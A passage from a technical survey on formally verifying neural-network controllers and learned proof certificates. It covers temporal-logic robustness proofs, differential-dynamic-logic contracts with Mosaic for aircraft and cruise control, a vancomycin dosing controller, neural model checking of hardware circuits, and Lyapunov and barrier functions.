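| Two state variables: reach a region between steps 75 and 100, avoid two others | 100 | 900 + 15 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 |
| Three state variables: reach a region between steps 35 and 50, avoid two others | 50 | 400 + 14 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 |
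| Cruise control, learned model | 53 | 265 + 9 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 |
| Cruise control, linear model | 53 | 159 + 9 | 17.1 to 39.0 | 139 | 17.1 to 39.0 | 5.5 |

The exact mode proved all four requirements. The approximate mode could not prove the first two, because its ranges include negative values.

The cruise-control requirement is that the gap must reopen within three steps of falling below the safe distance. Its large robustness margin of 15.9 suggests that the gap never fell that low, because it would then have had to grow by about 18 metres within 0.3 seconds to produce that margin. The proof is valid, but it probably shows only that the car never gets too close, which a simple safety property could express.

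Hashemi and colleagues used small networks to test how a more complex formula affects verification time. Verification took 78 seconds for a formula that requires visits to two regions in order, 1,955 seconds for three regions and 2,369 for four, although the number of steps rose only from 32 to 35. When they moved the last visit one step later, the formula became false for some initial states, and the verifier found this in 1,023 seconds.

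Their second method also works for smooth activation functions. It uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a number such that moving the initial state by a distance d changes the robustness by at most L·d. They divide the initial states into boxes and compute the robustness at each box's corners. If the smallest value at a box's corners is ρ and the box's diagonal is shorter than ρ/L, the robustness is positive throughout the box. For the tank requirement, L = 1 and the robustness is never below 0.1, so 25 intervals of width 0.08 complete the proof.

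Hashemi and colleagues call this method complete, but it can run forever if the smallest robustness is exactly 0. For example, if the tank's limit were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the requirement would still hold, but no interval ending at x = 1 would ever pass the test.

The method also takes a lot of computation. One test used a quadrotor model with six state variables, a controller with only 13 hidden neurons, and a run of 20 steps, or one second of flight. Hashemi and colleagues divided the initial states into 64 parts. Each part took about 125 minutes on average, for a total of 133 hours. For general nonlinear equations, their bounds on L were too loose to give any conclusive result.

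### When the dynamics are a learned model

Several of these proofs concern a neural network that imitates the physical system. Hashemi and colleagues trained it on one to four million simulated transitions to minimize the error in its predictions of the next state. They didn't prove a bound on this error, so, as with the pendulum model of Akintunde and colleagues, the results are guaranteed only for the learned model. For the system with three state variables, the margin is 0.0058, so even a small error over 50 steps could reverse the result.

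A large margin doesn't solve this by itself, because errors can accumulate. Suppose the real tank leaks 0.01 per step and the learned model omits the leak. In the model, a tank that starts at −1 stays there, so it meets the requirement x ≥ −1.1 with a margin of 0.1, ten times the error per step. But the real level falls to −1.11 at step 11, which violates the requirement.

If the true equations are available, a verifier can bound the learned model's error over a whole region. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) divides the region into boxes and replaces the equations in each box with a linear function plus a proven error range. Marabou then searches for a state where the learned model could be more than ε away from the true value. If it finds one, the method checks that state against the original equations. If the error there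 exceeds ε, the bound is false. Otherwise the linear function was too imprecise, and the method splits the box.

Once they have proved the bound, every run of the real system is also a run of

next state = N(x) + d, with every component of d between −ε and ε,

where N is the learned model. A proof that covers every such disturbance d also covers the real system. In the unrolled network, each step's disturbance could become an additional input. The method has handled systems with up to seven dimensions.

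One can also replace the learned model with proven bounds on the true equations, as CLIPPER does in *Closing the Loop*. The layers for a formula could in principle follow the last time step in CLIPPER's chain.

Neither approach helps when the equations are unknown, which is the situation that motivated learned models. Data can then support only a statistical guarantee. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses conformal inference, which turns the prediction errors on sample runs into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. *pacSTL* (2025) starts from reachable sets that carry a similar guarantee. It computes the lowest and highest value of each inequality over these sets and passes both through the minima and maxima of the formula. This gives a robustness interval that is correct with high probability, which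 the paper demonstrates on a quadrotor flight and an encounter between ships.

### Successors without the translation

Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, evaluate a temporal formula directly on the reachable sets and so avoid analysing one very deep network. Their logic, ProbStarTL, assumes a normal distribution over the initial states, cut off at the edges, and gives the probability that a run satisfies the formula. They compared it with the method of Hashemi and colleagues on the cruise-control requirement:

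| Time steps | ProbStarTL (seconds) | Formula as a network (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 76.0 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 137 |
| 50 | 29.0 | 357 |

ProbStarTL gave a probability of 0.9512 in every row, although the robustness was positive for all initial states and a formula that always holds should have probability 1. The cut-off probably explains the difference. Four variables can vary at the start, and 0.9512 is the probability that four independent normal variables all lie within 2.5 standard deviations of their means. If so, the formula holds for all the initial states considered, and the missing 5% is the probability of starting outside them.

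StarV is fast, but its closed-loop analysis requires a linear system model. Some of its published probabilities also need checking. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) considers the event that the gap between two cars becomes unsafe within T steps and stays unsafe for five more. It reports a probability of about 0.019 for T = 20 but 0.012 for T = 30. Allowing more time can't make the event less likely, so at least one of the figures must be wrong unless the two tests differed otherwise.

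Hand-written code for translating the formula can also introduce errors, as the wrongly encoded Aurora property in whiRL showed. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates its STL code automatically from a definition formally proved sound. The code is used to train networks to satisfy a formula, with smooth functions replacing minima and maxima, so it doesn't verify the trained network. The same approach could produce a translator for verification, and the proof would then also cover the step from the formula to the network.

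## Proving safety for unlimited time: differential dynamic logic with a network verifier

Unrolling a system covers only a fixed number of steps, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove safety for unlimited time with a method they call VerSAILLE. They use a theorem prover to show that every controller that stays within certain limits, which control engineers call a control envelope, keeps the physical system safe forever. They then use a network verifier to show that a particular network stays within those limits.

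### A contract for the tank

In the tank, the level x starts in [−1, 1], the controller drains u, and the next level is x − u. That level lies in [−1, 1] exactly when

x − 1 ≤ u ≤ x + 1.

Any controller, neural or not, that meets this condition at every level in [−1, 1] makes that interval an inductive invariant, so the level stays there forever.

The remaining step is an open-loop check that the network's output u(x) stays between x − 1 and x + 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. This holds because the linear bounds on u(x) from the section on nonlinear systems already put x − u(x) in [−1, 0.5]. The check needs only one copy of the network, however long the tank runs.

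whiRL 2.0 also proves some properties for unlimited time, by k-induction, but its solver receives the network and the system's transition rule together. With a contract, the network verifier never sees the physical system. This makes little difference for the tank, but a great deal for systems with differential equations that a network verifier can't process.

A contract is only valid for the system it was derived from. For the inlet from the first section, the condition becomes −1 − x ≤ u ≤ 1 − x. The network violates it at x = 0.8, where it outputs 0.5 and the upper limit is 0.2. If engineers retrain the network but keep the tank, they only have to repeat the network check.

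### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion. It writes a system as a short program and has rules for proving statements about all the program's runs. The statement for the tank is:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 → [(u := \*; ?(x − 1 ≤ u ≤ x + 1); t := 0; {x′ = −u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1})\*] −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

- u := \* gives u any value.
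- ?(...) discards the run unless the condition in brackets holds.
- {x′ = −u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1} lets the level fall at the rate u for any length of time up to one unit. Here x′ means the rate of change of x.
- The final star repeats the whole sequence any number of times.
- [program] P means that P holds after every possible run of the program.

Since the motion can stop at any moment, the statement also covers the levels between control decisions. It doesn't depend on the Euler approximation that changed some of the results in discrete time.

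KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for this logic. The user chooses the proof steps, and the program checks them. To prove a statement about a loop, the user supplies an inductive invariant, here −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Teuber and colleagues point out that this can work even without a formula that solves the differential equations.

### From the contract to a network query

Contracts for physical systems usually contain curves. In the cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues, a car follows another at a distance p and approaches it at a speed w. It can brake with a deceleration of up to B, and the controller makes a decision at least every T seconds. The invariant requires p > 0 and p ≥ w²/(2B), so that the gap is never shorter than the braking distance. Full braking is always allowed. Keeping the same speed is allowed only if the gap will still exceed the braking distance after T seconds:

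p − Tw > w²/(2B).

Suppose B = 100, T = 0.1, p = 5 and w = 25. The braking distance is 25²/200 = 3.125, so the car can still stop in time. But if it keeps its speed for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and a crash becomes unavoidable. One of the trained networks made a wrong decision near this state, and the simulated car crashed.

An existing method called ModelPlex turns the contract into a formula that is true exactly when a decision is allowed. Engineers had used such formulas to monitor controllers while they run. VerSAILLE uses them beforehand, by asking a network verifier to find an input and output that satisfy

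invariant **and not** allowed decision.

If there are none, the theorem prover's proof already covers every run of the system with this network. To make this step rigorous, Teuber and colleagues define a dL program that behaves exactly like the network. This yields a dL theorem about the closed loop, and KeYmaera X never has to process the network's weights.

### Mosaic: polynomial questions for linear verifiers

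Network verifiers generally can't answer this query directly. It contains polynomials such as w², and it mixes "and" and "or" in ways that their input format doesn't allow. Mosaic, the companion method, breaks it down into queries that they can handle:

1. It encloses each polynomial between straight lines with the OVERT algorithm and adds these lines to the query as linear constraints.
2. It divides the inputs into tiles that don't overlap. Each linear condition on the inputs is either true throughout a tile or false throughout it. Mosaic collects all the forbidden outputs for a tile in a single query.
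3. It leaves out the polynomials and passes each query to the star-set verifier nnenum.
4. For each counterexample, it finds the region of inputs where the same neurons are active. The network is linear there, so an SMT solver can check the original polynomials without encoding any neurons.

The last step removes false alarms. Suppose the tank's controller has to satisfy u(x) ≤ x² + 0.3, which it does. If the lower bounds on x² are its tangents at −1, 0 and 1, they give only x² ≥ 0 at x = 0.5, so the limit there appears to be 0.3 and the network's output of 0.5 looks like a violation. Between 0 and 0.5, the network computes u(x) = x. The SMT solver therefore searches this region for an x with x > x² + 0.3 and finds none, because x² − x + 0.3 is at least 0.05. The linear bounds also cause a false alarm between 0.5 and 0.6, where u(x) = 0.5, and the solver rules it out in the same way.

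With this step, Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks. The tiles keep the number of queries manageable. For one aircraft network, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas writing out every combination of conditions could have produced 39 trillion cases.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The main experiment tests vertical collision avoidance, as VenMAS did, but with larger networks that have six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. An earlier dL proof for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing, had established which advisories are safe, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse its contract and invariant.

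They assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision. They left out "clear of conflict" advisories. In the table, "strengthen" means that the aircraft has to accelerate harder towards the required speed.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample (hours) |
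|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
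| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

Listing every region with a counterexample took most of the time for the unsafe networks. In one counterexample, the aircraft has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network's next advisory is to descend. Six seconds later, the two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically, close enough to count as a near mid-air collision.

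Despite the two positive results, the system as a whole is unsafe, because when one of the safe networks advises a climb or a descent, an unsafe network makes the next decision. A partial search also found counterexamples for both "safe" networks when the other aircraft climbs or descends. The proof for the "do not climb" network needed the SMT step because the linear bounds alone produced false alarms.

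### Cruise control and the comparison with other tools

Teuber and colleagues compared running times on cruise control, not on the aircraft networks. Their larger cruise controller has 256 ReLU neurons and made unsafe decisions on about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it, starting some of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds it was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

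| Tool | Share of states | Result | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | All but the smallest gaps | Safe for unlimited time | 124 |
| NNV | 0.009% | Safe for 0.1 seconds | 711 |
| CORA, JuliaReach, POLAR | 0.009% | No result | – |

The 124 seconds don't include the work of finding and proving the contract, whereas the other tools start from the equations of motion alone. The comparison with general SMT solvers is fairer, because they received the same query. On the retrained network, Z3 stopped without an answer after half an hour, and cvc5, dReal and MathSAT did not finish within 12 hours.

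Teuber and colleagues also tried to use NNV to show that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV accepts only linear constraints, so they had to leave out the states near the invariant's curved edge, where mistakes are most dangerous. With one choice of settings, the original network passed this test too, even though it has known counterexamples.

In a third study, a controller for steering a zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but Mosaic then found potentially unsafe decisions in large parts of the input space. Testing had not revealed the problem because the simulation drew its gusts at random, and the sequences of gusts that lead to a crash are extremely rare.

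### Vancomycert: a limit on drug concentration

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to medicine. Its controller sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Every 12 hours, a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

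The model treats the body as a single volume V. A dose D, taken by mouth, adds the following concentration after t hours:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

The constants kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration from one dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the total is the sum over all doses. The peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as m·D, where m is a constant for each patient. If c is the current concentration and f(c) the dose, the contract is

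c + m·f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c between 0 and C_safe.

For example, suppose the concentration limit is 20 and each 100 mg adds at most 2. At a concentration of 12, the network may give no more than 400 mg. The contract guarantees safety for any number of doses as long as each dose peaks before the next is given, because the contribution of earlier doses can then only fall and the new dose adds no more than the remaining margin.

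The formula for C contains exponentials, but the contract is linear in c and the dose, so verifying the contract doesn't require Mosaic. Sirman and colleagues wrote the contract in Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks. Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. They proved in Rocq that the contract implies the limit on the concentration.

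The link between the two proofs is weaker than either proof, because Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a certificate to check, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle would go unnoticed. A second problem is that the only safe dose is 0 when the concentration is exactly C_safe, but Marabou's treatment of strict inequalities forced Sirman and colleagues to require a positive output. They therefore constrain the output to be less than a tiny amount ε when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and treat any such dose as 0.

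Other assumptions matter more for patients. The constants have to be right for each person, and the network check covers only temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and similarly limited ranges for the other inputs. As written, the theorem's total includes only the doses the controller gives, not any drug already in the blood at the start. The same argument should cover that drug if its concentration is already falling. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin by infusion for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

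The guarantee covers only overdoses. A controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them, because they wanted to demonstrate the method.

### Finding the contract

The main objection to this approach is that someone first has to find a contract and prove it. Researchers had already done this for the aircraft, but for a new system it can take an expert days, and VerSAILLE doesn't help with it.

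Programs can now do part of this work. *CESAR* (2023) fills in the missing conditions in a sketch of a control system. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) goes further by connecting the language model GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The model proposes proof steps, KeYmaera X reports where they fail, and the model summarises the problem and tries again. A wrong suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false theorem.

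They tested this on five systems that KeYmaera X could not handle automatically, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. The program proved all five safe, on a budget of at most 24 dollars each. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling system, while the program's first successful set of runs took 47 minutes. When the program also had to find the conditions for safe control, it succeeded on four of the five, on a budget of ten dollars each.

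None of these tests involved a neural controller, and a correct contract can be useless for one. In one of the five systems, a forest department adds predators and prey to keep both populations above a minimum. The program's solution brings both populations to exactly the point where births and deaths balance. A trained network would almost never output exactly the right number, so it would fail the check unless the contract left room for error. Another way to avoid the manual work is to train a second network to represent the invariant, as the next section describes.

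### Where the model and the real system differ

Even a correct contract covers only the system as modelled, and VerSAILLE's model assumes exact arithmetic and perfect actuators. In the tank example, the contract allows no draining at x = −1, and the network outputs exactly 0. If the real drain doesn't close completely, the level falls below −1.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, found a similar weakness in the cruise-control contract. It allows states where only full braking prevents a crash, so braking slightly less than intended is not enough. They revised the contract and proved the network safe even if its output is wrong by up to 1 unit of acceleration. Allowing for this error raised the verification time from 2 to 9.3 minutes. The two safe aircraft networks also passed verification with a small error allowed, under the original contract.

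Larger differences are harder to fix. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a contract for a car on a single-lane highway and then checked networks trained in a popular driving simulator. The simulator didn't match its own written specification. By default, "brake" lowers the target speed by one notch, so a car travelling well below its target can speed up in response.

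They switched to a setting that matched the specification and trained a new network, but the verifier still found 14,917 counterexample regions. For a second network, they made sudden braking by other cars more common during training. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead, but the verifier found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes. In a few of them, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the dL proof rules out. These few crashes occurred because the simulator's Euler steps were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

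A contract can still be useful when the network fails the check. Prebet and colleagues used their contract to monitor the first network during simulated drives and replace any forbidden decision with a safe one. When a car ahead braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in none with it.

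## Neural networks as proofs about hardware and software

In VerSAILLE, a neural network controls the system and a human expert supplies the invariant. For a system that contains no neural network, such as a digital circuit, engineers can instead train a network to serve as the proof that the system has a required property. The network assigns a number to every state, and the way this number changes from one state to the next proves the property.

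### Ranking functions and invariants

An inductive invariant proves that something bad never happens. To prove that something good eventually happens, we need a *ranking function*, which gives each state a number that never drops below some minimum and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the good event occurs. The number can fall only finitely many times, so the event must occur.

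A single neuron is enough for the tank. Let V(x) = ReLU(x), and suppose the good event is that the level drops to 0.5 or less. While x is above 0.5, the controller drains exactly 0.5 and the next level is still positive, so V falls by 0.5. V never goes below 0, so the level reaches 0.5 or less from any start. From 7.3, for example, it can stay above 0.5 for at most 14 steps. This proof requires checking only one step, whereas a ten-step search would settle only starting levels up to 5.5.

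V must fall by at least a fixed amount each time, because otherwise it could keep falling without ever reaching 0. This happens with the drain from the whiRL section, which removes half of the water above the mark at each step. In a digital circuit, the numbers can be integers, so every fall is at least 1.

A network can also represent an invariant as the set of states where its output is at most some threshold. For instance, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the distance from the mark, and the states where this distance is at most 1 form the tank's invariant [−1, 1].

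### Neural model checking

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, train ranking functions to prove LTL properties of circuits written in SystemVerilog, a hardware description language. Their method has four steps:

1. A program translates the negation of the formula into a *Büchi automaton*. This is a finite graph that changes state as the circuit runs. Some of its states are marked, and a run of the circuit violates the formula exactly when the automaton can follow it while visiting marked states infinitely often.
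2. The tool simulates the circuit and the automaton together, from random states and with random inputs. It trains a network on the recorded steps so that its output never rises, and falls whenever a step leaves a marked state.
3. It rounds the network's weights to integers and asks an SMT solver for any single step that breaks these two rules.
4. If the solver finds such a step, the tool adds it to the training data and returns to training. If none exists, every run visits marked states only finitely often, so no run violates the formula.

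For each recorded step, the training loss is ReLU(V(next) − V(now) + ε) if the step leaves a marked state, and ReLU(V(next) − V(now)) otherwise. The loss is zero exactly when the step satisfies the rules. Training has to bring the total loss to zero, because any remaining loss means that at least one recorded step breaks the rules.

One example is a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties again and repeats. It must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. A violating run therefore reaches a point after which the buffer is never full again, or never empty again. The automaton has a start state and one marked state for each of these two cases. It can move from the start state to a marked state at any time, but it can stay in "never full again" only while the buffer isn't full, and in "never empty again" only while the buffer isn't empty.

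| Buffer | Packets | Rank in "never full again" | Rank in "never empty again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Filling | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Filling | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Full | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Emptying | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Emptying | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The rank in "never full again" counts down to 1 as the buffer fills. It then jumps to 14, which is allowed because the automaton cannot continue from that state once the buffer is full. In the start state the rank is always 14, so moving to a marked state never raises it. Three hidden neurons are enough to compute all these values.

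The solver has to check one clock cycle of the circuit, two copies of the network and the automaton's transitions. Rounding the weights lets it treat everything as integer arithmetic on bits. The appendix of *Neural Model Checking* describes further simplifications, such as using shifts and additions to multiply by a fixed weight.

### The first comparison and a rerun

The tests used ten common circuit designs, including a timer, a display controller and a serial transmitter. Giacobbe and colleagues varied parameters such as the width of a counter to produce 194 tasks. A typical requirement is that, if the reset signal eventually stays off, the timer's output switches on infinitely often. Most tests used a network with hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. Each tool had five hours per task.

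The neural method completed 180 tasks. The academic model checkers nuXmv and ABC completed 117 and 57, and the better of two commercial tools, unnamed in the paper, completed 156. Training usually took less than five minutes and was faster than the final check on 97% of the tasks. Only four tasks needed retraining on counterexamples. On the serial transmitter, which does no arithmetic on its stored data, the established tools finished each task in under a second, while the neural method took a few minutes.

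A year later, the same group repeated the 194 tasks as part of a larger comparison, which also included a new version of its method. Subtracting the results for a newly added design gives these totals:

| Tool | Solved in 2024 | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model checking, first version | 180 | 172 |
| Neural model checking, new version | – | 178 |
| nuXmv | 117 | 172 |
| rIC3 | – | 104 |
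| ABC | 57 | 73 |
| Commercial tool | 156 | – |

The first version's large lead over nuXmv disappeared in the new version. A newer release of nuXmv and a machine with twice as much memory may explain part of the change. The number of tasks solved in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that neural certificates beat the best conventional tools. The evidence on speed is stronger and comes mainly from the new version.

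### Adding safety, and training with a MILP solver

The first version's ranking function must satisfy its conditions in every state, including states the circuit can never reach, so this version cannot prove safety properties or many others. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0, runs up to 63 and wraps around. Signal a is on while the count is below 60, and signal b is on at exactly 60. The requirement "a stays on until b comes on" holds when the counter starts at 0. A run that started at 61 would violate it immediately, so no ranking function can work for all states, even though the circuit never starts at 61.

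Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, solve this with a threshold κ. States where the network's output is at most κ form an invariant, and the rules apply only there:

- Every initial state has a value of at most κ.
- From any state with a value of at most κ, no step leads to a higher value.
- If the step leaves a marked state, the value falls by at least 1.

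The second rule makes the set an invariant, because a value that starts at or below κ can't rise above it. In the example of the counter, the rank is 61 minus the count while the automaton waits for b. The invariant excludes the states in which the requirement has already failed, so the same network proves both safety and liveness.

The new version also replaces gradient descent with a MILP solver, which reverses the usual encoding. When a MILP verifies a network, the weights are constants and the inputs are variables. Here the inputs are constants, taken from known steps of the circuit, and the weights are the variables. This would normally require products of two variables, a weight w and the output of an earlier neuron. But the hidden neurons in this network output only 1 or −1, so each product is either w or −w. If no weight is larger than P in absolute value and a binary variable d is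 1 when the neuron outputs 1, four linear constraints define the product z:

- w − 2P(1 − d) ≤ z ≤ w + 2P(1 − d)
- −w − 2Pd ≤ z ≤ −w + 2Pd

For d = 1 the first line forces z = w, and for d = 0 the second forces z = −w.

The tool starts with no training data and collects all of it from counterexamples. It first tries a linear function for each state of the automaton. If the solver finds that none fits the data, the tool adds a hidden neuron and tries again, up to five times. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the tasks, while the full method solved 87%.

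The 2025 comparison covered 11 designs and 634 tasks:

| Type of property | Tasks | Neural, new version | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

In total, the neural method solved 554 tasks and nuXmv solved 540. On the combined properties, the neural method was at least 100 times as fast as the best of the other tools on 43% of the tasks, and it solved some of the 18% on which all the others ran out of time. It had no such advantage on pure safety properties, where most tasks took every tool less than a second.

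The results also depended heavily on the design. All 16 failures on safety properties came from one circuit, which generates timing signals for a data bus, and the method solved none of the 16 liveness tasks for a load-store unit. The 634 tasks are variations on 11 textbook circuits, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on industrial chips, as Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that only two of the failures were timeouts. In most of the others, Gurobi crashed, found no solution within the chosen limits, or returned weights that didn't work when recomputed. With the SMT solver Z3 instead of Gurobi, the method completed 96% of the tasks, but Gurobi was about seven times as fast on those it solved.

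*Large Lemma Miners* (2025) presents a framework that uses language models to generate inductive proofs for hardware. The language model writes the proof as formulas, whereas in neural model checking the network's weights are the proof.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general pattern behind this work. A *proof rule* states conditions under which a property must hold, and a *certificate* is a function that meets them. A learner proposes a certificate based on samples, and a checker searches all states for violations of the rule and returns any it finds to the learner. Abate's group built FOSSIL, a tool that applies this loop to physical systems, with an SMT solver as the checker.

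For physical systems, the classic certificate is a *Lyapunov function*, which proves that a system settles at a target state. Engineers often derive it from the system's energy. It is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path. On levels from 0 to 1, the tank's ReLU(x) is a Lyapunov function for the target 0, because each step reduces it by at least half. Unlike a ranking function, a Lyapunov function can fall by a proportion of its value, so it proves that the system approaches the target but not that it reaches it. The drain that removes half of the water at each step has the same Lyapunov function, but it never empties the tank.

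Finding such a function by hand is hard when the controller is itself a neural network, so researchers often train both together. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can then check the conditions, but they expect a box of states, while a Lyapunov function usually works only on a region of another shape. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a condition to check for every state x in the box:

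V(x) ≥ ρ, **or** V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and the next state is in the box.

Here κ is a small positive number, unrelated to the threshold above. The first option exempts states outside the region V(x) < ρ. Any path that starts inside the region stays inside, because V only falls, so the region is an invariant. Every path in it converges to the target. In continuous time, the check usually leaves out a tiny area around the target, so it shows only that the system reaches that area and stays there.

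The exemption mattered in practice for a drone model that moves in a vertical plane. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) verified Lyapunov conditions for such a model over a six-dimensional box, using a trained network in place of the equations of motion. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports that, on its version of the problem, a formulation that required V to fall throughout the box always left counterexamples. With a condition restricted to a smaller region, the method produced verified controllers, including one that uses six distance measurements instead of the drone's exact state.

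The size of the verified region depends on how the network is trained. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024) trained networks to improve the verifier's bounds directly, instead of only correcting counterexamples. On the drone with limited measurements, the verified region was 164 times as large as the previous best method's, and verification was over 11 times as fast.

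A *barrier function* proves safety instead of convergence. It separates a set of safe states from the unsafe ones and shows that the system can't cross the boundary, which makes it an inductive invariant in the form of a function. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a closely related function V and check two conditions:

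- If V(x) ≤ 0, then x satisfies the safety constraint.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(next) ≤ 0.

They encode both as MILPs. Each solver run returns only one counterexample, so they first use a faster gradient-based search to find many at once, then remove them by further training. They also train neighbouring states to activate the same neurons, which reduces the number of linear pieces the solver has to consider. The method produced verified functions for all nine of their control tasks, which are the source of the *cersyve* benchmark in the network competition. As in VenMAS, the encoding requires piecewise-linear dynamics.

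Training on counterexamples can push V towards being positive everywhere, because that is the easiest way to satisfy both conditions. No state then has V(x) ≤ 0, so there is nothing to check. Yang and colleagues found that the safe set shrank during training and sometimes vanished. They counteract this by rewarding the network for including states that satisfy the constraint and enter the set in one step.

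In continuous time, the conditions also involve the slope of the network. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) encloses this slope between linear bounds. The method divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits those where the bounds are too loose. On two barrier functions, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On two others, it took 25 and 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The hardest of the six tests required about three million regions and 36 minutes. Some of these proofs show only that a safe control action exists in each state of the set, so the engineer still needs a controller that chooses one.

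### What a successful check and a failed search prove

None of these proofs depends on how the network was trained. Training data can miss important cases, and gradient descent can stop at a poor solution, but the solver checks the finished network in every state that the rule covers. A wrong network fails this check, just as a wrong proof step from GPT-5 fails in KeYmaera X. Unstable training is a practical problem, but it doesn't cast doubt on the proofs that passed the check. For example, between the two comparisons of neural model checking, the first version's score on the display controller fell from 14 out of 14 tasks to 3, while its score on a video controller rose from 0 out of 10 to 9.

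The conclusion depends on the solver, the translation of the circuit and the formula, the model of the system, and the check covering every state. Abate mentions a variant that replaces the solver with an analysis of the training samples, which gives only a statistical guarantee.

A failed check shows that the certificate is invalid, but the property may still hold. Suppose the learner proposes ReLU(x − 0.7) to prove that the tank's level x eventually drops to 0.5 or less. At x = 0.6, the function's value is 0 and can't fall, so the checker returns this state as a counterexample. But the next level is 0.1, so the property holds for this run. The learner needs a different function, such as ReLU(x).

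If gradient descent finds no suitable network, one may still exist. For example, the commercial tool solved all ten of the video controller tasks on which the first version failed in 2024. A MILP solver can show that no network of a given size, with weights up to P, fits the recorded steps. This rules out a valid certificate within those limits, because a valid one would fit every step, but a larger network might still work.

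For a circuit with finitely many states, every true property has a certificate of the kind used in the 2025 version, since a large enough network could store a separate value for each state. Such a network would be far too large for any realistic circuit. For physical systems, a true property may have no certificate, because a proof rule can be sufficient without being necessary. Abate lists closing that gap as an open problem. If the property is false, no valid certificate exists and the loop continues until it reaches its limit. Showing that the system is faulty requires an actual violating run, which bounded model checking can find.

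## Checking the verifier: linear-programming certificates and rounding errors

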